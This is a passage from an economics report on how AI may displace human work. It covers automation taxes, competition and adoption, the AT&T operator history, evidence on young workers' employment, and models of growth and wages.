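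Taxes may be another cause. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera calculated that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% and software and equipment at 5%, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). If both rates were simple surcharges, a worker who costs $100 before tax would cost $125.50, and a machine that costs $110 would cost $115.50. The firm would buy the machine even though the worker is cheaper before tax. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, in Adam Michel's newsletter, disputes the estimates and notes that commentators criticised the original study's methods. If the estimates are right, a government could reduce automation by taxing labour less, without a new tax on AI.

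### Taxing automation in practice

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing records and audits to measure automation so that it can be taxed. These could show that an existing firm has replaced its staff, but a new company that never hired anyone has no layoffs to count.

Some American proposals would instead charge for each token an AI model produces. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds tokens a poor basis for a tax, because they are an accounting unit that the AI provider can redefine. It also cites an estimate that the price of a token has been falling about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a fixed charge that started at 1% of the price would be twice the price a year later.

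Opponents also warn that business would move abroad. The technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey argues that taxing domestic AI makes untaxed foreign models more attractive. A tax on the employer's automated positions would avoid that problem, since it would apply whichever model the firm used. But the firm could still move the work abroad or lose customers to foreign rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore suggest international coordination or border charges like those some governments use for carbon.

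Real policies have so far been less direct. South Korea's so-called robot tax works through a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that the policy may be a cost-effective way to create jobs, but this research does not test a charge on each automated position.

Other economists propose different taxes. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* favours stronger taxation of income from capital. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a profits tax does not slow automation, but it can still raise money for displaced workers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as productive investment, which a tax on every automated position does not do.

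The Tax Foundation, an American research organisation, opposes a special tax on AI or automation and thinks it misguided to assume unprecedented disruption is imminent. In a Fortune commentary, its staff cite roughly 63 million hires in the United States in 2025 and the stable division of national income between workers and owners over the past century. In the model's terms, they are arguing that η is high. The right tax for ten firms would fall from 0.315 to 0.045 per position if new jobs replaced 90% of lost wages, and to zero if they replaced all of them.

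## Where competition speeds replacement and where it slows it

In the formal model of competing firms, the machine is already cheaper than the worker and customers get the same product from either. Both assumptions are often false in real industries, and competition can then keep people in work.

### The five cases side by side

| Case | Rivals | Pressure on price | Legal barriers | Work people still do | Employment |
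|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | A few robotaxi companies, plus Uber and Lyft | Some, but robotaxis usually cost passengers more | State permits and limits on freeways | Most rides, remote advice, cleaning | Unclear, because drivers choose their own hours |
| Diagnosis | Many hospitals and practices | Weak where insurers set the fee | High: many tasks require a doctor | Most scan reading, procedures, final responsibility | Rising |
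| Customer service | Many call centre operators and software suppliers | Strong | Few | Difficult cases and exceptions | Down 5.3% worldwide from its peak, up in the Philippines |
| Software | Very many companies | Moderate, since features matter too | Few | Choosing what to build, some reviewing, releases | Unclear |
| AI research | A handful of leading laboratories | Weak: they race on ability | Few so far | Setting priorities, judging results | No good figures |

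Of the five cases, only customer service has clearly lost jobs. It faces strong price pressure and few legal barriers, and people do not call much more often when calls become cheaper. Software companies also have many rivals and few legal barriers, but they can use much more code than they have. The number of rivals therefore does not predict what happens to jobs. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the ratings of price pressure are rough judgements.

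### How competition speeds replacement

Suppose two call centre operators bid for the same contract. Each spends $4.50 to answer a call, of which $4 is wages. One of them gives half of its calls to an AI agent that costs 20 cents a call instead of $4, so its average cost falls to $2.60. It can now bid $3 and earn 40 cents a call, while its rival would lose $1.50 on every call at that price. A monopolist could make the same saving, but it could also keep its staff and just earn less, because no rival could underbid it and take the contract.

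New companies can force established ones to decide whether to replace staff with AI. Waymo had no taxi drivers to dismiss, and AI-native radiology practices can plan their work around software from the start. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) cites a Salesforce report in which small businesses expect to adopt AI more easily than large competitors with rigid structures. Salesforce sells AI to small businesses, so it has a commercial interest in reporting their optimism.

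Foreign rivals matter most when a product can be sold across borders. A bank can buy call handling from Manila and a software company can buy code from almost anywhere, so a country that protects these jobs by law may lose the work to firms abroad. A taxi ride has to take place where the passenger is, so New York can keep driverless taxis off its streets without losing rides to China. The AI laboratories that called for a slowdown wanted a joint one because their products can also be sold across borders.

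Competition also puts firms with slow human checks at a disadvantage, especially if buyers take the first offer, as the AI agents in Microsoft's simulated market tended to do. A firm under pressure has reason to cut these checks first, because skipping one saves time immediately, while any harm may appear months later or fall on someone outside the company.

### How competition slows replacement

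An established company can use some of its profit to keep its workers, as Uber and Lyft may have done when their fees fell in San Francisco, but only as long as it has profit to spend.

Falling wages should also slow automation, as they do in the formal model. Rising wages had the opposite effect in American farming, where farmers were slow to adopt tractors until real agricultural wages doubled between 1940 and 1950. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), a history of automatic telephone switching, cites the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, who found that this wage growth was the most important reason tractors displaced horses. But minimum wages and the cost of living limit how far pay can fall, while AI can keep getting cheaper.

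Some firms compete by offering customer service from people. Klarna now treats human contact as a premium service, which makes commercial sense only if customers who dislike chatbots could switch to a competitor. A sole supplier has less reason to pay for human contact.

Errors can drive customers away too, but only if customers notice them. A customer will notice a missing parcel, but a patient usually cannot tell whether software has overlooked a tumour. In Project Deal, people with the weaker bargaining agent didn't know they were getting worse prices. Competition offers little protection against cheap, error-prone systems when customers can't judge the work, so the law has to set the standard.

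### Do firms with more rivals adopt AI sooner?

Research has not settled where competition speeds or slows replacement, partly because it is easier to measure which firms use AI than how competitive their markets are. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied the annual reports that large American companies must file with the financial regulator. They used a language model to score each company from 1 (no sign of current AI use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). The share of firms scoring 4 or 5, meaning they at least used AI in production, rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025.

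In software and services, 77% of firms scored 4 or 5, compared with 31% in health care equipment and services, 23% in transportation and 3% among utilities. The amount of work that a company already does on computers seems to explain the low scores of both utilities and supermarkets better than the level of competition does. Utilities often have local monopolies, but supermarkets compete hard on price, and no company in the group that includes them scored 4 or 5.

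Technology firms with more employees had adopted more AI. Yu and colleagues suggest competitive pressure as one possible reason, but large firms also have more data and can spread the cost of a new system over more sales. The study does not separate these explanations. Adoption also does not always mean replacement. Outside the technology sector, firms that used AI deeply had about 20% more staff, perhaps because growing companies could afford the technology. In *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market*, Gans models AI that predicts demand and finds that it complements labour.

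Adopting AI may also lower profits before it raises them. Non-technology firms testing AI in particular products or processes had profit margins almost 3 percentage points lower than firms with little or no AI, after adjusting for lasting differences between firms and for the year. When the researchers also adjusted for trends within each sector, the gap shrank and could have been due to chance. If the drop is real, a firm with a 2% margin might not survive it, while a firm with little competition could wait for the benefits.

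Cement provides a more direct test, although the technology is older. In *Finding Mr. Schumpeter*, Macher, Miller and Osborne (2021) examined every decision American cement plants made between 1973 and 2013 about installing a kiln that used less fuel. Plants were more likely to install one when fuel was expensive, local demand was good and few competitors were nearby. Macher and colleagues explained in an earlier version that competition can leave each plant with too few sales to recover the kiln's cost.

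The same arithmetic could apply to AI. Suppose a system costs $1 million a year to run, however much a company uses it, and saves $1 on each customer request. In a market with 3 million requests a year, a monopolist would gain $2 million a year from it. If five equal companies share the market, each would handle 600,000 requests and lose $400,000 a year by using the system.

This obstacle is weaker when a company can rent a general-purpose model and pay only for what it uses, which a cement plant cannot do with a kiln. Yu and colleagues found no clear link between AI adoption and spending on buildings and equipment. They think this is because most firms buy AI as a service. However, a company still has to connect a rented model to its own records and retrain its staff, and a company with lower sales does not pay proportionally less for this work.

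Firms' beliefs about their rivals may also affect whether they adopt a technology. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes research suggesting that companies adopt technology partly because they fear falling behind and partly because a rival's use of it is evidence that it works, though the researchers could not fully separate the two motives. If companies underestimate how many rivals have adopted a technology, publishing accurate figures could speed adoption more cheaply than a subsidy.

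### Why innovation can rise and then fall with competition

Studies of innovation offer a reason why competition might both speed and slow replacement. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by the number of patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and treated lower profit margins as a sign of stronger competition. Innovation rose with competition until average margins fell to about 5% of sales, after deducting the cost of capital, and then declined as competition increased further.

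Their explanation depends on whether a firm is level with its rivals or behind them. The profits in this example are invented.

| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit when two firms are level | 4 each | 1 each |
| Profit of a firm that is ahead | 6 | 5 |
| Profit of a firm that is behind | 0 | 0 |
| Gain for a level firm that moves ahead | 2 | 4 |
| Gain for a firm behind that catches up | 4 | 1 |

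Fierce competition doubles the reward for pulling ahead, because evenly matched firms earn little. But it cuts the reward for catching up from 4 to 1, because a firm that catches up only enters a price war. When competition is mild, many industries consist of evenly matched firms with little reason to pull ahead, and more competition spurs them to innovate. When competition is fierce, more industries have a leader and followers with little reason to catch up, so further competition reduces innovation.

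More innovation could also reduce competition, for example if a successful inventor drives out its rivals. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that followed privatisations, the European single market and rulings by Britain's competition authority, and found a curve of the same shape.

The same reasoning may apply to a call centre that installs a chatbot, although patents record new inventions and the call centre is adopting someone else's. Two equally efficient call centre operators would both be tempted to automate first. A small operator far behind them might decide that automating would be expensive and lead only to a price war it could not win, and close or sell instead. Its workers could then lose their jobs to a more automated rival even though their own employer never automated.

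AI can also change how much competition there is. Firooz, Leduc and Liu used job advertisements that list AI skills to estimate how quickly American industries were adopting AI. Between 2010 and 2018, if the share of such advertisements grew by one standard deviation more in one industry than in another, the largest firm's share of sales typically rose by about 8 percentage points more in that industry. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was close to zero.

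In Firooz and colleagues' model, large firms adopt AI first and take sales from the rest, until AI becomes cheap enough for smaller firms to adopt it and win some back. The turning point comes when about 15% of firms use AI, and they put the current American figure at about 18%. If they are right, AI will now start to spread sales among more companies, which would strengthen the pressure to automate that *The AI Layoff Trap* describes. But they also found that firms' markups (prices relative to costs) rose with AI use in both periods, so competition does not yet seem to force companies that use AI to pass all their savings on to customers.

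### AT&T and the telephone operators

The American telephone company AT&T took most of a century to replace its switchboard operators. Early telephones had no dial, so a caller asked an operator, almost always a young woman, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last exchange, on an island off California, in 1978.

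Smaller rivals adopted automatic switching much sooner. After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1894, about 6,000 independent telephone companies entered the market within three years, and by 1907 they had around half of it. Strowger offered his system to Bell, which did not reply, so his customers were independents. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Automatic switching suited small towns, where a company could not easily pay an operator to staff the switchboard all night. According to Telephone Collectors International, a few larger independents also used it to compete with Bell in cities such as Los Angeles and Chicago.

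Independents advertised lower costs, no wrong connections and no operator listening in, while Bell advertised personal service. Bell's operators knew their customers by name, took messages, made wake-up calls and called the police. Its managers also thought that dialling made customers do work the company should do.

But competition did not make automation common. In 1910 only about 300,000 of more than 11 million subscribers could dial their own calls. If the independents still had half the market, dial users made up roughly one in 20 of their customers. The early machines could also cost more than the people they replaced. The Telecommunications History Group records that constant repairs and adjustments made a dial system that opened in Albuquerque in 1902 more expensive than a switchboard with operators. The company that ran it sold out in 1906.

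AT&T gradually defeated or bought most of the independents, partly by denying them access to its long-distance lines. It had the money, engineers and factories to automate. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) argues that automation took so long because operators' work was connected to almost everything else the company did. Operators timed calls for billing, helped lost callers and handled emergencies. Dialling required new telephones, new directories and millions of customers who knew how to dial. Numbers in large cities began with the name of an exchange, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters next to the digits.

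Their model shows why a company might not automate even one task in such a system. As an invented example, suppose automatic switching and automatic billing each save 10 cents a call, but using a machine for one and a person for the other adds 15 cents in confusion and extra work. Automating switching alone then makes each call 5 cents more expensive. Automating both saves 20 cents a call, but the company has to pay for two conversions. Automating only one task loses money whenever the mismatch costs more than the machine saves, even if the machine is free.

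Once AT&T had solved these problems, a city's size largely determined when it converted to dial service. A network of 1,000 telephones has about 500,000 possible connections, and one of 45,000 has more than a billion. Operators' work therefore became much harder as a city grew, and machines saved the most in the largest cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500.

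Historians and economists disagree about the role of wages. Price argues that the steep rise in operators' pay during and after the First World War was probably the main reason Bell changed its mind. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert earlier. They might have done so if a shortage of workers had driven the decision. Both could be right, since a national rise in pay may have persuaded AT&T to begin, while city size determined where it went first.

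AT&T might have automated sooner if it had faced competition, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt it. Regulators let the company earn a return on its equipment, which gave it a reason to buy machines. Several competing companies would each have had fewer subscribers to pay for the conversion, as with the cement kilns. They add that Britain finished converting only in 1976 and Australia in 1991. This argument is weak because state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows what competition would have done. The independents' early start suggests that rivals bring a new machine into use sooner, but it does not show that they would have finished converting faster.

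### What happened to the operators

The number of telephone operators grew from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 around 1950 because people made far more calls, then fell to 40,000 by 1984. In cities that switched to dialling, the drop was immediate. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) compared cities before and after the change and found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80%.

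Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as before. More of them became secretaries and typists or worked in restaurants, for similar or slightly lower pay. This is reinstatement in a broad sense, since other businesses found uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Reinstatement was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when displacement seems to have outweighed it.

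Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next and compared them with similar women in cities that still used switchboards. Ten years later, the operators whose cities had automated were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Averages for all young women in a city would not have shown this loss. The telephone switch did only one job, so it could not take over the typing work that the next generation moved into, whereas a general-purpose AI model might.

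### What decides the direction

The effect of competition depends mainly on whether a machine can provide the whole service more cheaply than people do, including the cost of its errors, its supervision and the changes it requires elsewhere in the business. Until it can, competition protects workers, because a firm that automates early has to charge more or accept a loss. Once it can, competition puts firms that wait at a disadvantage. Replacement in a competitive industry could therefore be slow for years and then happen quickly. AT&T could spread its conversion over six decades because few of its customers could switch to another company.

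A firm must also sell enough to recover what it spends on replacing people with AI. Renting AI makes this easier for small firms, so competition is more likely to speed replacement in an office than in an industry where each firm needs its own fleet of vehicles. If customers value being served by a person and can tell when they are, some firms will keep people and charge for them. A law that requires a person to do the work slows replacement only if it binds every firm that can serve the same customers, including foreign firms.

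Call centres already meet most of the conditions for rapid replacement, at least for simple requests. Robotaxis do not yet meet them, but if fares fall as far as S&P Global expects, competition will start to push out human drivers, whom it now helps to protect. A hospital that wanted to undercut its rivals by replacing its radiologists with AI would first need permission.

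## How far human work could shrink

Call centres employ too few people for their job losses to show how AI is affecting work in general. National figures, which cover far more workers, show small losses up to late 2026, mostly among young people in office jobs. Because these figures cannot show how small the human share of work could eventually become, economists use models to estimate it. The results depend heavily on whether there are essential tasks that machines remain unable to do.

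### What the counts of lost jobs leave out

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimated that American construction jobs linked to data centres, which house AI's computers, had grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider construction trend. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explains why subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading. The layoff count leaves out companies that freeze hiring or do not replace people who leave, as Klarna did. The construction figure measures growth above a trend, not a headcount, and the work ends when the building is finished.

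The layoff count can also be too high. The advocacy group TechEquity argues in *AI & Jobs* that many companies blamed AI for cuts that corrected over-hiring during the pandemic or were meant to impress investors. Swings in the monthly figures give this claim some support. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so a few large announcements, or a change in what companies tell investors, could explain much of the difference.

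Even at face value, 208,000 layoffs over three and a half years is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers hired more than 5 million people a month in 2025. Goldman Sachs also modelled AI's net effect, which should capture some of the hiring that never happened, and as of June put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. That estimate depends on a guess about how those industries would have grown without AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that a Goldman memo in October described effects spreading from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

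Surveys of firms measure whether they use AI, not whether it has replaced human work. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 25% of business establishments use AI, but a shop where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a company that has automated its call centre. The bureau widened the question in November 2025 to cover any business function, so earlier figures are not comparable.

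*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) reviews firm-level research which found that firms adopting AI move work away from routine roles without employing fewer people overall. It also cites a study in which start-ups built around AI employed 25% fewer people than other start-ups of the same age. Layoff counts do not capture this difference, because they leave out people who were never hired.

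### The dispute over young workers

The most closely watched evidence concerns people aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. An occupation is exposed if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks, as in programming or customer service.

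*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) reports in an August 2026 update that employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the economy as a whole showed no widespread displacement.

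The 19% gap compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in less exposed ones, so it can be larger than the share of exposed jobs lost. If employment in less exposed occupations rises from 100 to 110 while employment in exposed ones falls from 100 to 89, the gap is 19% but the fall is 11%. Most of the adjustment has come from firms hiring fewer young people, so the layoff count would not include it.

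Several details are consistent with AI being the cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. Employment has fallen for young people in work that relies on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well, but has risen for experienced workers in jobs that depend on practice. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the theory that high rates caused it.

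But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors list reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) is named for this last objection. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses the government's monthly household survey, also reports a relative decline among young workers in exposed jobs. It cautions that this decline does not establish a general loss of employment among young people, and its test could not rule out interest rates as a cause.

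Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that the unemployment rate among new graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. The conclusion was the same when they included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.

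These results can be reconciled. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job is still employed, so the loss appears in the payroll records but not in the unemployment rate. The payroll records, however, cannot show whether the restaurant job was a temporary setback. On present evidence, AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some office jobs, though nobody has established by how much, and has not yet reduced overall employment by much.

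### Why a few remaining tasks can limit everything

Bottleneck tasks, which machines cannot yet do, can hold back a whole economy as well as a single job. A small invented economy shows how. It makes fitted kitchens, which takes three tasks (cutting, designing and fitting), and its output is

output = 3 ÷ (1/cutting + 1/designing + 1/fitting),

where each word stands for the amount of that task done. One worker can do one unit of any task. With one unit of each, output is 1. If machines did unlimited cutting and designing but one person still did all the fitting, output would rise only to 3. A second fitter would raise the limit to 6, while another thousand machines would add nothing.

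The general version depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, as in Demirer and colleagues' model of software production:

output = (sum of share × task^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The kitchen economy has three equal shares and σ = 0.5. Whenever σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task that machines do in unlimited amounts contributes a term of zero to the sum. If those tasks used to account for a share *s* of the economy's income, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

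(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this formula to the United States. Software is about 2% of GDP, and work that someone could do remotely at a computer is perhaps a third. The table shows how many times larger output would become if machines did such work in unlimited amounts.

| Share of the economy that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
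|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third (all remote-capable work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. At that value, unlimited free office work would make the country less than a fifth richer. The result is very sensitive to σ, and the calculation assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining tasks, output would rise further, just as a second fitter doubles the limit in the kitchen economy.

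Historical evidence supports the idea that spreading machines to new tasks matters more than improving them at old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls nearly to zero.

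Their projections include the automation of research, so machines help find the ideas that produce better machines. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually drops to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

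Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 13% by 2040 for the fast case, which the blogger considers too slow. The blogger expects at least 30%, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. They disagree mostly about dates, and both sides accept that the largest gains arrive only when machines take over nearly all the tasks that hold output back.

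### Wages before and after the last task

People who do bottleneck tasks can become rich, but only under some conditions. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy in which machines take over increasingly complex tasks. Wages then depend on whether investment in machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, outpaces automation, which pushes people into fewer tasks.

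The kitchen economy can illustrate the race. It has two workers, who move to whatever tasks are left. Each machine does one unit of any task that machines can do. The wage is what one more worker would add to output.

| What machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 4 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 89% |
| Cutting and designing | 4 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 33% |
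| Cutting and designing | 20 | 4.29 | 1.53 | 71% |
| Everything | 20 | 7.33 | 0.33 | 9% |
| Everything | 200 | 67.33 | 0.33 | 1% |

When machines can design, the wage falls by 44%, although fitting still needs people. Both workers now work as fitters, and there are too few machines to keep them supplied with designs and cut wood. If the number of machines then grows to 20, fitters become scarce and the wage rises to 1.53. Once machines can also fit kitchens, the wage drops back to 0.33 and stays there, however many machines the economy adds.

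Korinek and Suh describe several possible outcomes for wages. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, or if automation is slow enough. They collapse if human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it. They can also fall well before that point if automation grows faster than investment. Automated research could raise the income of both workers and owners, but a shortage of something in fixed supply, such as land, could make the fall in wages worse.

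Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that some finite amount of computing power can replicate any human work, including physical work done through robots, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food. Restrepo uses this term whether or not machines can do the work. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, is valuable, but growth does not depend on it.

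Machines eventually take part in all essential work. Otherwise its human part would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until automating it paid. In the simplest case, where all work is essential, output becomes

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replicate all human work),

where A is the value of one unit of computing. People and computers now add to each other's output and no longer multiply it. A worker earns the cost of the computing that would do the same job, which is more than nothing, since computing remains scarce. But that wage stops growing while computing power continues to grow, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

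This could take a very long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and all the world's computers about 10²¹. If replicating a person takes as much computing as a brain performs, replicating 8 billion people would take about 80,000 times today's computing capacity. He also cites an estimate that computing could ultimately reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

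Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did then. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving would raise total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already uses its workers efficiently.

The guarantee only compares wages with those in an economy with no computing power, so it allows a large pay cut when machines learn the last task. In the kitchen economy, that step cuts each worker's pay from 1.53 to 0.33, a fall of more than three-quarters. The guarantee still holds because two workers with no machines would earn the same 0.33 each. The zone would also have to compete with the machines for land and energy. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and the returns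 to land together would still rise. A worker who owns no land, however, would not benefit from the returns to it.

The limit on wages also applies to supplementary work. Firms leave this work to people because so many are available to do it that their pay is below the cost of the computing that could replace them. If pay rose above that cost, firms would use machines instead. Millions of people could therefore keep their jobs even though the economy would produce almost as much without them. Restrepo contrasts this with today's economy, which would collapse if half of all workers quit.

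### When firms made only of machines undercut human ones

Economists who model automation usually ask which tasks a machine can do. Imas and colleagues, two of whom work at both Google DeepMind and universities, ask which groups of people and machines make the best firms. They distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which determines how well a group works together as it grows.

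In their example, a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. Products need both skills, so the same kind of averaging as in the kitchen economy gives a coder working alone an overall competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. An AI system with a skill of 4 at each task would score higher than each person in a test but would be less competent than the team.

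A firm's best size depends on how well its members coordinate. For human specialists, who score 0.75 for coordination in the example, the best size is six, because a larger team loses more in meetings and misunderstandings than it gains from dividing up the work. At 0.95 the best size is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per member, and a single AI firm could supply a whole large market. One organisation would then replace the many separate AI systems in an industry, although Imas and colleagues expect regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI suppliers to prevent this.

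People can lose their jobs in this model in two ways. In the first, a firm does better with a mix of people and machines than with either alone, and it replaces people a few at a time. In one simulation, as AI's skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4, the number of specialists in a mixed firm falls gradually from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker).

The other simulation has separate human and AI firms. AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves. When coordination is 0.80, an AI firm makes about 12.2 units per machine, compared with 13.8 per person in the human teams. A machine costs the same as the lowest wage people will accept, so human firms survive and all twelve specialists have jobs. At about 0.85, AI firms make as much per machine as human teams make per person. Just beyond that point, they can undercut the human firms at any wage people would accept,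 and employment drops from twelve to zero.

There would have been no warning of this in the employment figures, because employment would have stayed full until the human firms closed. Workers' pay might have been a hint, since in this example it falls towards the minimum as the AI firms catch up. An economy can also shift from a slow rise in unemployment to a sudden one if better coordination gives machine-only firms an advantage over mixed ones.

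AI systems currently coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, and an estimate that doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40% to 60%. The estimate ignores the value of finishing sooner. Weak coordination could explain why models that match experts on many tests have changed employment so little. If so, an improvement in teamwork too small for any current test to detect could change employment a great deal, even though the next improvement in test scores might not.

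Jones and Tonetti's projections give another reason not to extrapolate from years of little change. In the version that continues past trends, they compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people always keep 3% of tasks. Growth looks the same in both for about 75 years, so growth data from that period could not be used to tell which future was coming.

In both models a long calm can also continue, so it isn't evidence that a sudden loss is coming, either. Measuring what drives the change would give better evidence. Imas and colleagues suggest testing how output grows as more copies of a model work together, comparing firms' spending on AI with their spending on staff, and tracking the share of each market that goes to firms with hardly any staff.

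### Steady progress on tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether AI itself improves suddenly. Their paper, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, contrasts two patterns. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them. In a rising tide, they improve at short and long tasks together.

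The researchers took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, wrote realistic examples of them, and gave these to 41 language models. People with experience of the work then scored each answer from 1 to 9. A 7 meant the answer only just met the minimum standard a manager would accept without changes, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's.

Across all models, 60% of answers scored 7 or more and 27% scored 9. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long, a much smaller drop than in METR's time-horizon data, which rest mainly on software tasks that a program can check. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, they will succeed at 88% to 97%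 of text-based tasks by 2030, depending on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound because progress could slow.

Although the study tested thousands of tasks, it covers only part of the economy. The researchers kept only tasks on which, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and they left out purely physical work. Repair and maintenance had the highest success rate, 69%, because the tasks tested were the written parts of the job, not the repairs. Each task was also self-contained, with the necessary information supplied.

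Steady improvement at individual tasks can still lead to a sudden change in whole jobs. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that must all go right, and failures are independent. An AI system that succeeds at each task 70% of the time completes all ten about 3% of the time. At 88% per task it completes all ten 28% of the time, and at 97% it does so 74% of the time. An employer who looked only at finished work would see a useless system become usable within a few years, even though it had improved steadily. Real failures are not independent, and a person can catch some of them, which would make the change more gradual.

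TechEquity raises a related objection to studies that predict job losses from the tasks AI can do. Of the 28 widely cited publications it reviewed, 13 found or predicted significant displacement, 13 found the effect unclear, and 2 expected new jobs to offset the losses. More than half of the first group relied on an AI model to judge what AI could do. Mertens and colleagues avoid much of this problem by having experienced workers score actual answers. Their results still do not show that an employer would replace anyone, because a job also includes the work of fitting its tasks together.

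### Work that people want from people, and work that needs hands

Some human work might survive because customers want a person, even if a machine could do it just as well. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but people still watch human tournaments. Jones and Tonetti list professional sport, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night among the tasks that people may keep for several decades.

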